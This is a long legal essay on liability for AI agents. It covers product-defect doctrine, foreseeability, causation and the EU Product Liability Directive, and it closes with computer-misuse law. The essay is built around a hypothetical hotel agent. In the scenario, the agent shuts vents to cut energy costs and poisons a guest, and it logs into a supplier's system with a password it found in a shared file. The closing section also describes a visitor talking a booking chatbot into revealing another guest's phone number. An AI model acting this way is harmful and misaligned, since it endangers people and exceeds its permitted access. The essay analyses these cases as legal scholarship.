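The manufacturing claim also failed in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where a driver using Tesla's Autopilot hit and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. Stempel (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed that claim but let a jury hear the design and warning claims. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a defence firm's account, attributes the dismissal to Florida law's distinction between design and manufacturing defects.

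Identical copies alone do not defeat a manufacturing defect claim, though. If a car's drawings specify steel bolts and the factory fits aluminium ones in every car, the cars are all alike, but they all depart from the design. Lerch argues similarly that a conventional program's specification serves as its blueprint and coding is part of making the product, so a bug in every copy could be a manufacturing defect. Lerch doubts that this will become the prevailing view, but the argument works well for the towel program, because the rule called for 100 towels and the code ordered 10,000.

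The manufacturing-defect test works badly for the agent because it assumes that a specification defines how the product should behave. Training produced the weights, the deployer copied them accurately, and no specification covers what the agent should do about a vent at 2 a.m.

A claimant could reply that the developer did publish a design, in a document such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. If training counts as manufacturing, a model that injures someone by departing from that document has a manufacturing defect. The Restatement requires an intended design, but that design need not be an engineering drawing. The Florida Attorney General's complaint in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) describes the Model Spec as setting "policies and requirements" for developing OpenAI's products, although the state relies on this to establish a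 Florida court's jurisdiction over OpenAI's parent foundation, not to prove a defect.

Warning everyone that training is imperfect is not a sufficient defence for developers, since a bottler is liable for bottles that crack even though it knows some will. Developers have a better argument that these documents are too general to measure a product against. An inspector can check whether glass is three millimetres thick, but deciding whether a model gave the right weight to a user's interests takes judgement, and two careful readers of the same document may disagree. Strict liability for every departure would also encourage companies to publish less about what they intend.

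The claimant would have a better case if the deployer's system prompt contained a narrow prohibition, such as never reducing ventilation below the legal minimum, because anyone with an airflow meter could tell whether the agent complied. The deployer would argue that its product consisted of the weights and the prompt together, that the hotel received both intact, and that the product as designed failed to achieve an aim expressed in the prompt. A court could go either way, but the deployer's argument seems stronger. If failing to achieve an aim were a manufacturing defect, a car with badly designed brakes would have one too, because its maker intended it to stop.

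The AI LEAD Act would largely rule out this approach. It defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so such behaviour could not count as a departure from the design. The guest could still use the deployer's written promises as evidence of a bad design or, under a separate part of the bill, as an express warranty, which is a more natural use for them.

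### Design defects and the ventilation lock

In a design claim, the plaintiff accepts that the product was made as designed but argues that the design itself was defective. Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) requires proof of a *reasonable alternative design*, one that would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and whose omission left the product not reasonably safe. Sharkey reports that few courts have adopted this demanding requirement, but that most use some form of *risk-utility test*, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits.

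The AI LEAD Act would require claimants who allege that a developer failed to take reasonable care to show an alternative design, unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill would separately make developers strictly liable for a "defective condition", but it does not define that term. Judges would have to decide whether strict liability claims also require an alternative design.

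A claimant can propose an alternative design that changes the system around the model, even though nobody can offer a better set of weights. For example, a conventional program between the agent and the vents could refuse any command to reduce the airflow below a safe level. Engineers can specify this program, inspect its code and test it at every relevant airflow setting.

Lerch explains why a manufacturer might prefer not to write explicit safety rules. Correcting a known bug in a written rule usually costs little compared with an injury, so the risk-utility test comes close to requiring that such rules be correct. A manufacturer that trains a model for the same task may have to show only that it tested the model reasonably well. The law could therefore reward companies for replacing checkable rules with approximate ones. Lerch argues that approximation is acceptable only where a correct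 solution would be too expensive or computationally infeasible. Recognising a pedestrian may meet that condition, but keeping a vent open does not.

To see how the weighing works, suppose the deployer has sold the agent to 50,000 hotels, which makes 18.25 million hotel-nights a year. Each poisoning costs $4 million, counting all the losses that follow from it, and the lock costs $1 million a year to build and maintain. It passes the test if

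hotel-nights × reduction in the incident rate × loss per incident > cost of the lock.

Without the lock, suppose there are four incidents per 100 million hotel-nights. The result then depends on how many of them the lock prevents.

| | No lock | Effective lock | Weak lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 100 million nights | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Expected incidents a year | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Expected loss a year | $2.92 million | $0.73 million | $2.19 million |
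| Yearly saving from the lock | | $2.19 million | $0.73 million |
| Worth $1 million a year? | | Yes | No |

The lock breaks even when it prevents about 1.4 incidents per 100 million nights. It might prevent fewer if most poisonings happened another way, for example because the agent left the vents open but switched off an extractor fan in the boiler room. The claimant would then need to propose a lock that also covered the fan.

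Whether the agent is defective also depends on the deployer's scale. A deployer with only 10,000 hotels would save about $0.44 million with the effective lock and could reasonably leave it out if the price were still $1 million. The same agent would then be defective only if a large company sold it, which is odd because the guest is in equal danger either way. This problem disappears if the cost rises with the number of hotels, since at $20 per hotel the effective lock is worth having at any scale.

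### Who could know the rates

Nobody may have the numbers this calculation needs. Without a lock, 0.73 injuries are expected a year, so a deployer monitoring all 50,000 hotels would have about a 48% chance of seeing none in a year. The chance would be 58% with the weak lock and 83% with the effective one, so a year without injuries is weak evidence about which system the deployer has. Ruling out a rate of four injuries per 100 million nights with 95% confidence would take about 75 million nights without an injury, or just over four years across all the hotels, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

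The deployer can learn faster by counting dangerous commands instead of injuries. Suppose only one wrongful vent closure in 100 hurts anybody. Four injuries per 100 million nights would then mean 400 closures, or 73 a year across the 50,000 hotels. A single hotel would average one closure in almost 700 years, but the building controllers record these commands, so the deployer could collect the logs from all the hotels, count the closures the lock would have blocked, and estimate its value with some confidence.

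So the company selling the agent can get much better evidence than the guest or the hotel. Sharkey treats this as a reason for product liability, because manufacturers are better placed to test products and track what goes wrong, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to do it. The comparison is with drug makers, which must keep watching for side effects after approval because trials cannot show how a drug will affect everyone who later takes it. But a deployer that never collects the logs will have no damaging data to disclose. Courts should be slow to reject a claim because data is missing when only the defendant could have gathered it.

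### How claimants plead design defect without rates

The families suing over chatbots have no incident rates either. They plead design defect by pointing to decisions that people made. Zane Shamblin, 23, died by suicide in 2025 after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (McGuireWoods, 2025) summarises his parents' complaint, in which they allege that safer alternatives were feasible. They say the system could have ended conversations about self-harm, directed users reliably to crisis help, or used protections already in place elsewhere. The last allegation helps their case because a safeguard already in use is plainly feasible.

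Other plaintiffs make claims, still unproven, about the earlier stages of training and testing. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the parents of a sixteen-year-old argue in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT's "reinforcement mechanisms" made harmful answers foreseeable. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled the safety team and compressed months of testing of the GPT-4o model into a week. It also quotes OpenAI's later admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

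All these theories restore the tracing assumption by moving the argument from the model's words to a decision somebody made, but some are easier to prove than others. Anyone can understand what a cut-off for conversations about self-harm would have done. To win on the training theory, a claimant needs experts to show that different rewards would have produced a safer model without making it worse in other ways, and nobody can show that by reading the weights.

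*Benavides* suggests that the simpler approach can persuade a jury. The plaintiffs did not have to explain how Autopilot's software perceived the road. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes one of their main theories, that Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, including the two-lane street where the crash happened. A conventional rule could have prevented drivers from switching it on there. The jury awarded $242 million, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. The hotel guest would make a similar argument about the missing lock.

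The AI LEAD Act would help a guest who cannot identify a particular fault. A court could infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not due solely to other causes. Carbon monoxide poisoning after a building system shuts the vents seems a fair candidate for that inference.

### What people expect

Under the older American test, the *consumer expectations test*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs in *Raine* rely on it, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes, and so do Shamblin's parents. The test is attractive for learned systems because it requires neither a specification nor an incident rate.

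The weakness of the consumer expectations test is that people may have no settled expectations of a new technology. Users may disagree, for example, about how a chatbot should respond to a joke about death. The California judge who rejected product claims against social media companies made the related point that users experience a platform differently and so expect different things from it. Advertising can create shared expectations, but then a company's liability depends partly on how boldly it advertised.

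The test works best where a learned system replaces something familiar and worst where it does something people have never used a machine for, so the hotel case is easier. Hotel guests expect the air in their rooms to be safe, whether a caretaker, a thermostat or a model controls the vents. It does not matter that the guest never bought the agent, because Florida extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders decades ago, as the Middle District of Florida noted in *Garcia*.

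### Warnings about behaviour nobody wrote

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger that was not obvious. Most American courts ask whether the warning was reasonable. The AI LEAD Act would require the claimant to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The developer would not have to warn about dangers obvious to an ordinary user, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18.

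A developer may be unable to predict that its model will close a particular vent on a particular night, but it can still know that agents under pressure to cut costs sometimes ignore other goals, and it can tell customers how to guard against this. A hotel manager would learn almost nothing from "AI can make mistakes", but could act on "Do not connect this agent to ventilation without an independent carbon monoxide alarm", which identifies the danger and a way to avoid it. The warning has to reach the hotel because the guest never sees the agent's instructions.

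The placement of a warning also matters. In *Benavides*, the warning claim survived partly because drivers might have struggled to find information about Autopilot's risks in an owner's manual on the car's touchscreen. A claimant does not need to show a record of obeying warnings. The mother in *Garcia* alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Judge Conway found this sufficient at the pleading stage. However, a claimant who ignored a warning they were given will usually lose.

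Under the Restatement (Third), a seller can have a duty to warn after the sale if it learns, or should learn, of a substantial risk. Sharkey connects this with *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added to its equipment. An AI developer that learns what customers have connected to its model could have a similar duty. If the deployer's logs recorded 73 wrongful vent closures in a year, a failure to warn would be hard to defend, even if nobody had foreseen the first one.

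### The European test and continued learning

European law does not require a claimant to choose among these categories. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. The standard is objective, so it does not depend on what this guest believed. Lerch notes that some scholars call the formula empty, and that courts make it concrete by considering the size of the danger, the cost of avoiding it and how easily the maker could have detected the danger. The ventilation lock would therefore matter in Europe too, but the guest would not have to present it as a complete alternative design. The claim would be stronger if the agent reduced the airflow below a mandatory safety minimum.

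The new directive lists circumstances that courts must consider, including one written with learned systems in mind. The 2022 proposal, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to a product's ability "to continue to learn after deployment". According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, the final version also covers the ability to gain new features once the product is on the market.

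Suppose the agent keeps notes from night to night. In its third week it records that closing the vents reduced the energy bill, and from then on it closes them more often. The deployer could truthfully argue that the agent it sold contained no such note. The clause weakens that argument, because the agent was already able to learn the habit when it was sold, and a court must consider how that ability affects safety. The clause does not make every learned change a defect. A deployer that had prevented the agent from learning anything that affected the airflow would have a good answer.

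The clause matters less for most trained models than its wording suggests because, as Lerch observes, most systems do not keep learning once they are in use. If the agent's weights were fixed before the sale, its tendency to close vents was already in them, even if nobody had discovered it, and the guest can rely on the general test of expected safety. Under the directive's recitals, too, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Arguing only that the behaviour was unexpected is therefore a poor answer to the claim that the agent was defective, although the directive's separate defences and rules of proof may still affect whether the guest recovers damages.

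## Product liability: foreseeability, causation and the maker's defences

Suppose a court accepts that the agent was defective because the deployer sold it without a ventilation lock. The guest must still prove that the missing lock caused the injury. American and English courts usually also require that the maker could have foreseen that kind of injury. Even then, the deployer may have a defence, such as that the defect appeared only after the sale.

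### The argument that nobody could have foreseen it

The foreseeability argument predates today's AI agents. *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow, 1996) describes a hypothetical air traffic control system called Alef, in which many small programs, some written by other programs, change as they interact. Karnow expected such systems to make some "pathological" decisions, meaning surprising ones with destructive results.

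An injured person normally has to prove two kinds of causation. *Cause in fact* means that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's act or product. Because any event has countless causes, courts also require *proximate cause*, which limits liability to the causes for which somebody should pay. They decide this largely by asking whether the injury was reasonably foreseeable. Karnow argued that nobody could foresee what Alef would do, so a court could not fairly treat any of its programmers or users as the proximate cause. Strict liability would not solve this problem, because the claimant must still prove causation. Karnow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous robots in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), and *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) restates the argument for current AI.

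Calo gave a hypothetical example of the foreseeability problem in a 2018 column for Communications of the ACM. A manufacturer gives a hybrid car the goal of saving fuel and some freedom to experiment. After about a month, the car finds that it performs better if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the carbon monoxide kills everyone in the house. The designers had considered crashes and empty tanks, but not that the car might run its engine in the garage overnight.

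Calo expected American courts to handle ordinary driverless-car crashes without much trouble, but called unforeseeable categories of harm a "truly baffling question". Even strict liability requires the category of harm to be foreseeable. A demolition company must pay if its explosions bring down a nearby parking garage, however careful it was. But in 1954 a Washington court refused to extend liability to a case in which vibrations from explosions led mink to eat their young.

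### The kind of harm and the route to it

The usual reply is that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not how it came about. The classic British authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). In 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in. A lamp fell down the hole and broke, and its flame ignited paraffin vapour, causing an explosion that severely burned the younger boy.

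The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the claim. The House of Lords allowed it because anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might suffer burns, as the boy did. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" that "behaved in an unpredictable way".

American law can reach the same result through section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, in the volume on physical and emotional harm. The section limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. For example, handing a small child a loaded gun is wrong because the child may shoot somebody. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, the section excludes liability for that injury because it didn't result from the risk of a shooting.

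The guest has a strong claim under either rule. The agent needed a lock because carbon monoxide can build up when vents close, and carbon monoxide injured the guest. The deployer did not have to foresee which vent would be closed, when or why. Calo's car also seems less puzzling. Anyone who designs a car to start its own engine should consider where the exhaust will go, and the designers' failure to do so is no defence, because courts apply the standard of a reasonable designer.

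The Court of Appeal set limits later the same year in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800°C. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the claimant. Industry had used such covers for more than 20 years, and only experiments after the accident revealed that the heat made the material release water, which turned to steam. The claimant argued that a splash was foreseeable and could have burned him in much the same way. He lost because the court held that the eruption was a different kind of accident.

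It is hard to see why burns from an exploding lamp count as ordinary burns when burns from an erupting bath do not. According to the case summary *Doughty v Turner Ltd*, the Privy Council doubted the decision in 2004. The best explanation is that people knew lamps were dangerous, but nobody suspected the cover. The danger was also unsuspected in *The Wagon Mound* (1961), where the Privy Council established the modern test. The trial judge had found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil spread on water would burn.

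A closed vent is dangerous whoever closes it, and the deployer knew that the agent could close vents. This weakens the argument a deployer will make, that a tendency hidden in billions of weights is like the unknown chemistry of the cover in *Doughty*. The comparison would be much better if the agent had changed the mixture of laundry chemicals to save water, and the new mixture had given off a poisonous gas that no chemist knew it could produce.

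### Drawing the category too widely

This reply depends on how a court describes the harm.

| Description | Foreseeable? | Result if courts use it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closes this vent at 2 a.m. to save energy | No | Makers nearly always win |
| Someone breathes bad air because the agent cuts the ventilation | Yes | Makers pay for the danger the lock was meant to prevent |
| An AI agent injures somebody | Yes | Makers never win on this point |

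Suppose the agent shuts down a fan, the sudden silence wakes a guest, and the guest trips over a suitcase in the dark. If the risk is described as "an AI agent injures somebody", this injury was foreseeable even though it has no connection with air quality, and foreseeability no longer excludes anything. A workable description should suggest a precaution. "Bad air" suggests a lock or an alarm, but the only precaution the broader description suggests is perhaps not selling agents at all.

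The wide description may still be useful in a negligence claim, which the guest could bring alongside the product claim. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that American courts consider foreseeability at up to three stages. A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care, and a jury normally decides whether the defendant was careless and whether the injury was closely enough connected to the carelessness. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty decision. Most states have kept it there, and many of their judges examine the particular injury so closely that a novel AI accident might never reach a jury.

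Abungu proposes that judges treat physical injury from an agent's "misalignment, malfunction, or misuse" as foreseeable when deciding whether a duty of care exists, and leave the narrower questions to the jury. That seems sensible as long as the jury actually considers them. Gabriel Weil and Herbosch, whose work Abungu builds on, also think it should be enough that the general risk or category of harm was foreseeable.

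Abungu's main reason is that developers choose unpredictability. They could build simpler systems that people can inspect, but they prefer accuracy and let the rules emerge from training. Abungu concludes that they should not escape liability because the result surprised them. The argument is weaker against the developer than Abungu allows, since no simple decision tree could do what a general-purpose agent does, and the alternative might be no product at all. It is much stronger against the deployer, which could have kept the agent and put a conventional lock between it and the vents.

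A rule based on what companies know can also discourage them from finding out. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, points out that ordinary people cannot predict how AI systems will fail, while the companies that could learn more by testing have little incentive to do it. Testing carries a legal risk because the results can become evidence. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts routinely use manufacturers' internal risk assessments to establish which hazards they knew about or could have known about. The "could have known" part matters because a company gains nothing by avoiding tests if courts hold it to what reasonable testing would have revealed. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack also alleges foreseeability.

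### Proving the cause from rates

Even a foreseeable injury must have resulted from the defect. In a civil case, as Lord Reid put it in *Hughes*, the claimant has to make this "more probable than not", which means a chance above 50%. The guest may have only the rates from the earlier example, four poisonings per 100 million hotel-nights without a lock and one with an effective lock. The chance that the lock would have prevented this injury is

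(rate without lock − rate with lock) ÷ rate without lock = (4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 75%.

The lock would have saved three out of every four guests poisoned. We can't tell from the figures which three, so each guest has a 75% chance of being among them, and each can prove causation. The weak lock reduces the rate only from four to three, so the chance is 25% and every claim fails.

American courts have used this calculation in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. If people exposed to a substance develop a disease at more than twice the usual rate, more than half of their cases would not have occurred without the exposure. In 1995, a federal appeals court applied this doubled-risk rule in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a suit over birth defects and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. The claimants lost because their experts could not show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. In the hotel case,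 the "exposure" is the missing lock. Leaving out the effective lock quadruples the risk, but leaving out the weak one raises it by only a third.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long criticised the rule because rates show only a net difference. Suppose the weak lock prevents three of the four original poisonings but causes two new ones, perhaps by jamming vents that were already shut. The rate still falls from four to three, which implies that a guest poisoned in a hotel without the lock would have had a 25% chance of being saved by it, when the chance was in fact 75%. The true chance may therefore be much higher than the minimum that the rates give.

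Rates also describe the average hotel, not the particular one where the guest stayed. A tumour seldom shows what caused it, but the building controller keeps a log of the agent's commands. Suppose the weak lock covers the vents but not the boiler-room extractor fan, and most poisonings involve the fan. If the log shows that the agent closed a vent, the lock would almost certainly have prevented the injury, whatever the average rate. If the agent switched off the fan, the lock would have made no difference. The 25% figure is the best available estimate only if the lock fails at random or the log is missing.

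Logs won't establish the cause in every case. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing tort law already has the basic tools for AI harms, but accepts that even a detailed investigation may not isolate the cause. Its example is the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, which might have resulted from poor human oversight, inadequate sensor programming or wider flaws in the system.

The 50% threshold also makes total damages differ from the harm that a lock would have prevented. Four poisonings at $4 million each cost $16 million. The effective lock would have prevented $12 million of that, but a deployer that left it out pays the full $16 million. The weak lock would have prevented $4 million, but a deployer that left it out pays nothing (though at $1 million a year the weak lock was not worth its cost anyway). If courts awarded each guest a share of the loss equal to the probability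 of causation, total damages would equal the harm that the missing lock would have prevented, $12 million for the effective lock and $4 million for the weak one.

American courts have divided damages by probability when a claimant could not identify whose product had injured her. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which Karnow discusses, many companies had made the same drug, and the California court made each one liable for its share of the market unless it could prove that its own product had not caused the injury. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, includes market-share liability among the existing doctrines that might apply to AI. That doctrine wouldn't help the hotel guest, who knows whose agent closed the vents but not whether a better one would have left them open.

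### When the defect appears after the sale

Product liability traditionally judges a product as it was when the maker sold it. That makes sense for a kettle, which the maker never sees again. Suppose the deployer sold the hotel a safe agent in January, then replaced the underlying model in June with one that closes vents. Under the traditional approach, the deployer could argue that the product was sound when sold. An American claimant would have to argue that the June update was itself a defective product, or that the deployer was negligent in sending it.

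The European Union's new directive keeps this defence but removes most of its value for connected software. A manufacturer cannot rely on it if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. A deployer that can replace the model overnight therefore remains answerable for the June version. The directive's recitals, which are its opening explanatory statements, apply the same reasoning to machine-learning algorithms, so the deployer may still be liable for a habit that the agent picks up from its own notes.

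Updates may also determine which law applies. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a day earlier than planned before a correction published in May 2026. Under the recitals, an older product that is substantially modified by an update or continued learning counts as reaching the market again on the date of the change. A guest injured in 2027 could argue that a major new model had brought the old agent under the new directive.

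### When nobody could have discovered the defect

The defence best suited to learned systems lets a manufacturer escape liability under the directive if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. If the product remains under the manufacturer's control, knowledge gained after the sale counts too.

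The deployer's defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, and the defect here is the lack of a lock. An engineer could have discovered that by asking what the agent was able to do to the vents, even if, as the deployer might argue, no feasible test could have revealed a fault that injures four people in 100 million nights. The problem would also have shown up in the controllers' logs almost at once, since at 73 wrongful closures a year across all the hotels, the chance of a month without any was about 0.2%.

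The defence is more plausible when a failure arises only in conditions nobody had reason to test and leaves no trace until someone is hurt, but even then the objective standard makes it narrow. The employer in *Doughty* was not negligent, because it had no reason to suspect the cover. A manufacturer relying on the directive's defence would find it harder to succeed on the same facts, because a simple experiment would have revealed the danger.

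The answer may also depend on the country, because member states can keep existing laws that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. They can also introduce new ones for specific categories of product, if the public interest justifies them and they are proportionate.

### Modification and misuse by others

Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it back on the market or into service, becomes its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. If the hotel had hired a programmer to retrain the agent for boiler repairs, it might have met that definition, but typing "cut the energy bill as far as you can" is just using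 the product. The new manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not change.

Makers often blame the user. Tesla argued in *Benavides* that the driver should have intervened, as Rane recounts, but the jury still held the company partly responsible. In Europe, a product must be safe for reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. It is foreseeable that hotels will ask an energy-saving agent to save as much energy as it can. Listing every conceivable side effect in a manual would not protect the deployer, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

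The hotel's carelessness would not reduce what the deployer owes the guest either, although the two companies may later argue over who bears the cost. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the award, as it might if the guest had taken the battery out of the carbon monoxide alarm. The deployer also cannot rely on a liability cap in its contract with the hotel, since the directive does not allow contracts to limit the injured person's claim.

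### Disclosure and presumptions

The guest may still know very little about why the agent closed the vents. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form. The recitals extend disclosure to documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it already holds. A court could therefore order the deployer to go through its logs and count the wrongful closures. If the deployer refuses to disclose what it must, the court presumes the agent was defective.

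Disclosure covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A deployer that never collected the hotels' logs may have nothing to hand over, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Under the recitals, a court would presume a defect if a product lacked logging that the law required, but that doesn't help where no law required logging.

A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals' example is an exploding glass bottle. An agent that shuts off the air to an occupied bedroom seems a good candidate, even though every component did what engineers expected. Once the guest has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the injury is typical of that defect, as carbon monoxide poisoning is of blocked ventilation.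 The guest might then win without producing any rates. The deployer can rebut each presumption, for instance by proving that a cracked boiler flue would have poisoned the guest even with the vents open.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. The recitals mention machine learning, and under them the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. This lower threshold could matter a great deal in countries whose courts ordinarily require a high degree of probability, where a claimant who shows a 75% chance might otherwise lose. It probably won't help a claimant who can show only 25%.

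European judges had already moved in this direction under the old law. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. In 2017 the court allowed national judges to infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling suits learned systems well because thousands of customers may run copies of the same weights, so proof that one copy is defective is strong evidence that the others are too.

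### Losses that fall outside

These advantages apply only to the losses the directive covers: death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction of data that is not used professionally. If the agent wiped a guest's holiday photographs from the hotel's server, the guest could claim the cost of recovering them, but a consultant who lost client files could not. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create a claim by themselves. The photographer whose text appeared in the brochure is a natural person, but the directive does not cover the copying of a text.

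The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the deployer had built its agent on such a model, the guest could sue the deployer for a defect in the model, but not the volunteers who released it.

American law has no general set of presumptions like these, although several writers want courts to develop something similar. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes extending the malfunction doctrine from product liability to negligence, and extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. The EU considered a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove but never adopted it, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes. A European hotel that wants to recover the price of 10,000 towels therefore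 has to rely on its contracts and national law, without the help that the Product Liability Directive gives its guest.

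## Computer misuse: who gained access, and whether it was permitted

Later that night, the agent logged in to a supplier's stock system with a password it had found in a shared file. The login caused no injury or damage, so product liability law is of little use to the supplier. The supplier would have to rely on computer misuse law, which legislators wrote with human hackers in mind.

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), creates crimes, but a victim can also sue under it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a civil claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, did so without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Nearly every computer on the internet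 counts as protected. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts as loss, so the supplier could reach $5,000 by hiring a security firm to check what the agent had accessed.

Access and lack of authorization are the external elements, which concern what happened and not what anyone was thinking. Intent is a separate requirement.

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 defines the prohibited conduct more broadly. Section 1 covers causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, even if the attempt fails. Access is unauthorized if the person has no right to control access and no consent from anyone who does. The Act creates only criminal offences, so an English supplier could report the login to the police but could not claim damages under the Act.

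### What a program is for

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. It spread far faster than he expected and brought many machines to a halt. A jury convicted him under a provision of the CFAA that covered only access without authorization. Morris argued on appeal that he had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all on the same network, and so had at most exceeded that permission.

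The federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Morris's program, a worm, had entered other computers partly through holes in two programs, one for sending email and one for looking up a computer's users. The court held that Morris had not used either of them "in any way related to their intended function". He had used them to get into computers without permission, rather than to send mail or look up users.

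The court relied on the specification assumption. Both programs' code allowed what Morris did, so the court could call the access unauthorized only by comparing what the programs did with what somebody meant them to do. Even here the comparison was slightly difficult, because the hole in the mail program was a testing feature that its author had written deliberately and that many installations still had switched on, though nobody who ran a mail server wanted strangers to take it over.

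English judges have reasoned in much the same way. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The court accepted that anyone who runs a mail server normally consents to receiving email, but held that this consent did not cover messages meant to disrupt the server. The charge was unauthorized modification of a computer, a different offence under the 1990 Act, but the question of consent was similar.

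### Gates that are up or down

The Supreme Court took a different approach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). An acquaintance had offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren had a valid password, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court reversed his conviction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) summarises the rule that people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from off-limits areas of a computer, such as restricted files or databases, but not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. The Court compared this to gates, since a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it.

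This test relies less on a specification than *Morris* did, because a judge need not ask what the database was for. It still requires that somebody has set the gate, and that the gate is either up or down when the defendant arrives. The Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and workplace policies can count too.

The House of Lords had already faced a similar question in *Allison* (1999). An American Express employee could open any customer's account on her screen but had permission to open only those assigned to her. She opened others and passed the details to people who forged cards. The Lords held that her access to the unassigned accounts was unauthorized even though no technical barrier stopped her.

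### Whether persuading a model passes a gate

A mail program has one main job, but a developer trains a general-purpose model to respond to almost any text. If that is the model's intended function, someone who types a misleading message and reads the reply is using the model as intended, whatever the reply contains. If a hotel chatbot's function is defined narrowly as taking bookings, a guest who asks it for a poem has gone outside that function, though nobody would call that hacking. It is more useful to ask whether the operator restricted access to particular information and the user got past the restriction.

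Suppose the hotel has a booking chatbot, and a visitor persuades it to reveal another guest's phone number. Whether that access was permitted depends largely on how the hotel built the chatbot. If a conventional program checks who has logged in and gives the model only that person's booking, the other bookings are behind an ordinary gate, which a visitor cannot open by talking to the model. A visitor who found a flaw in the checking program would be in much the same position as Morris.

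The harder case is a chatbot that can read every booking, where the only safeguard is a line in its system prompt telling it not to disclose them. A prosecutor would argue that other guests' records are obviously off limits and that a restriction still counts even if it is easy to get around. Morris's worm also guessed passwords by submitting words until a program accepted one.

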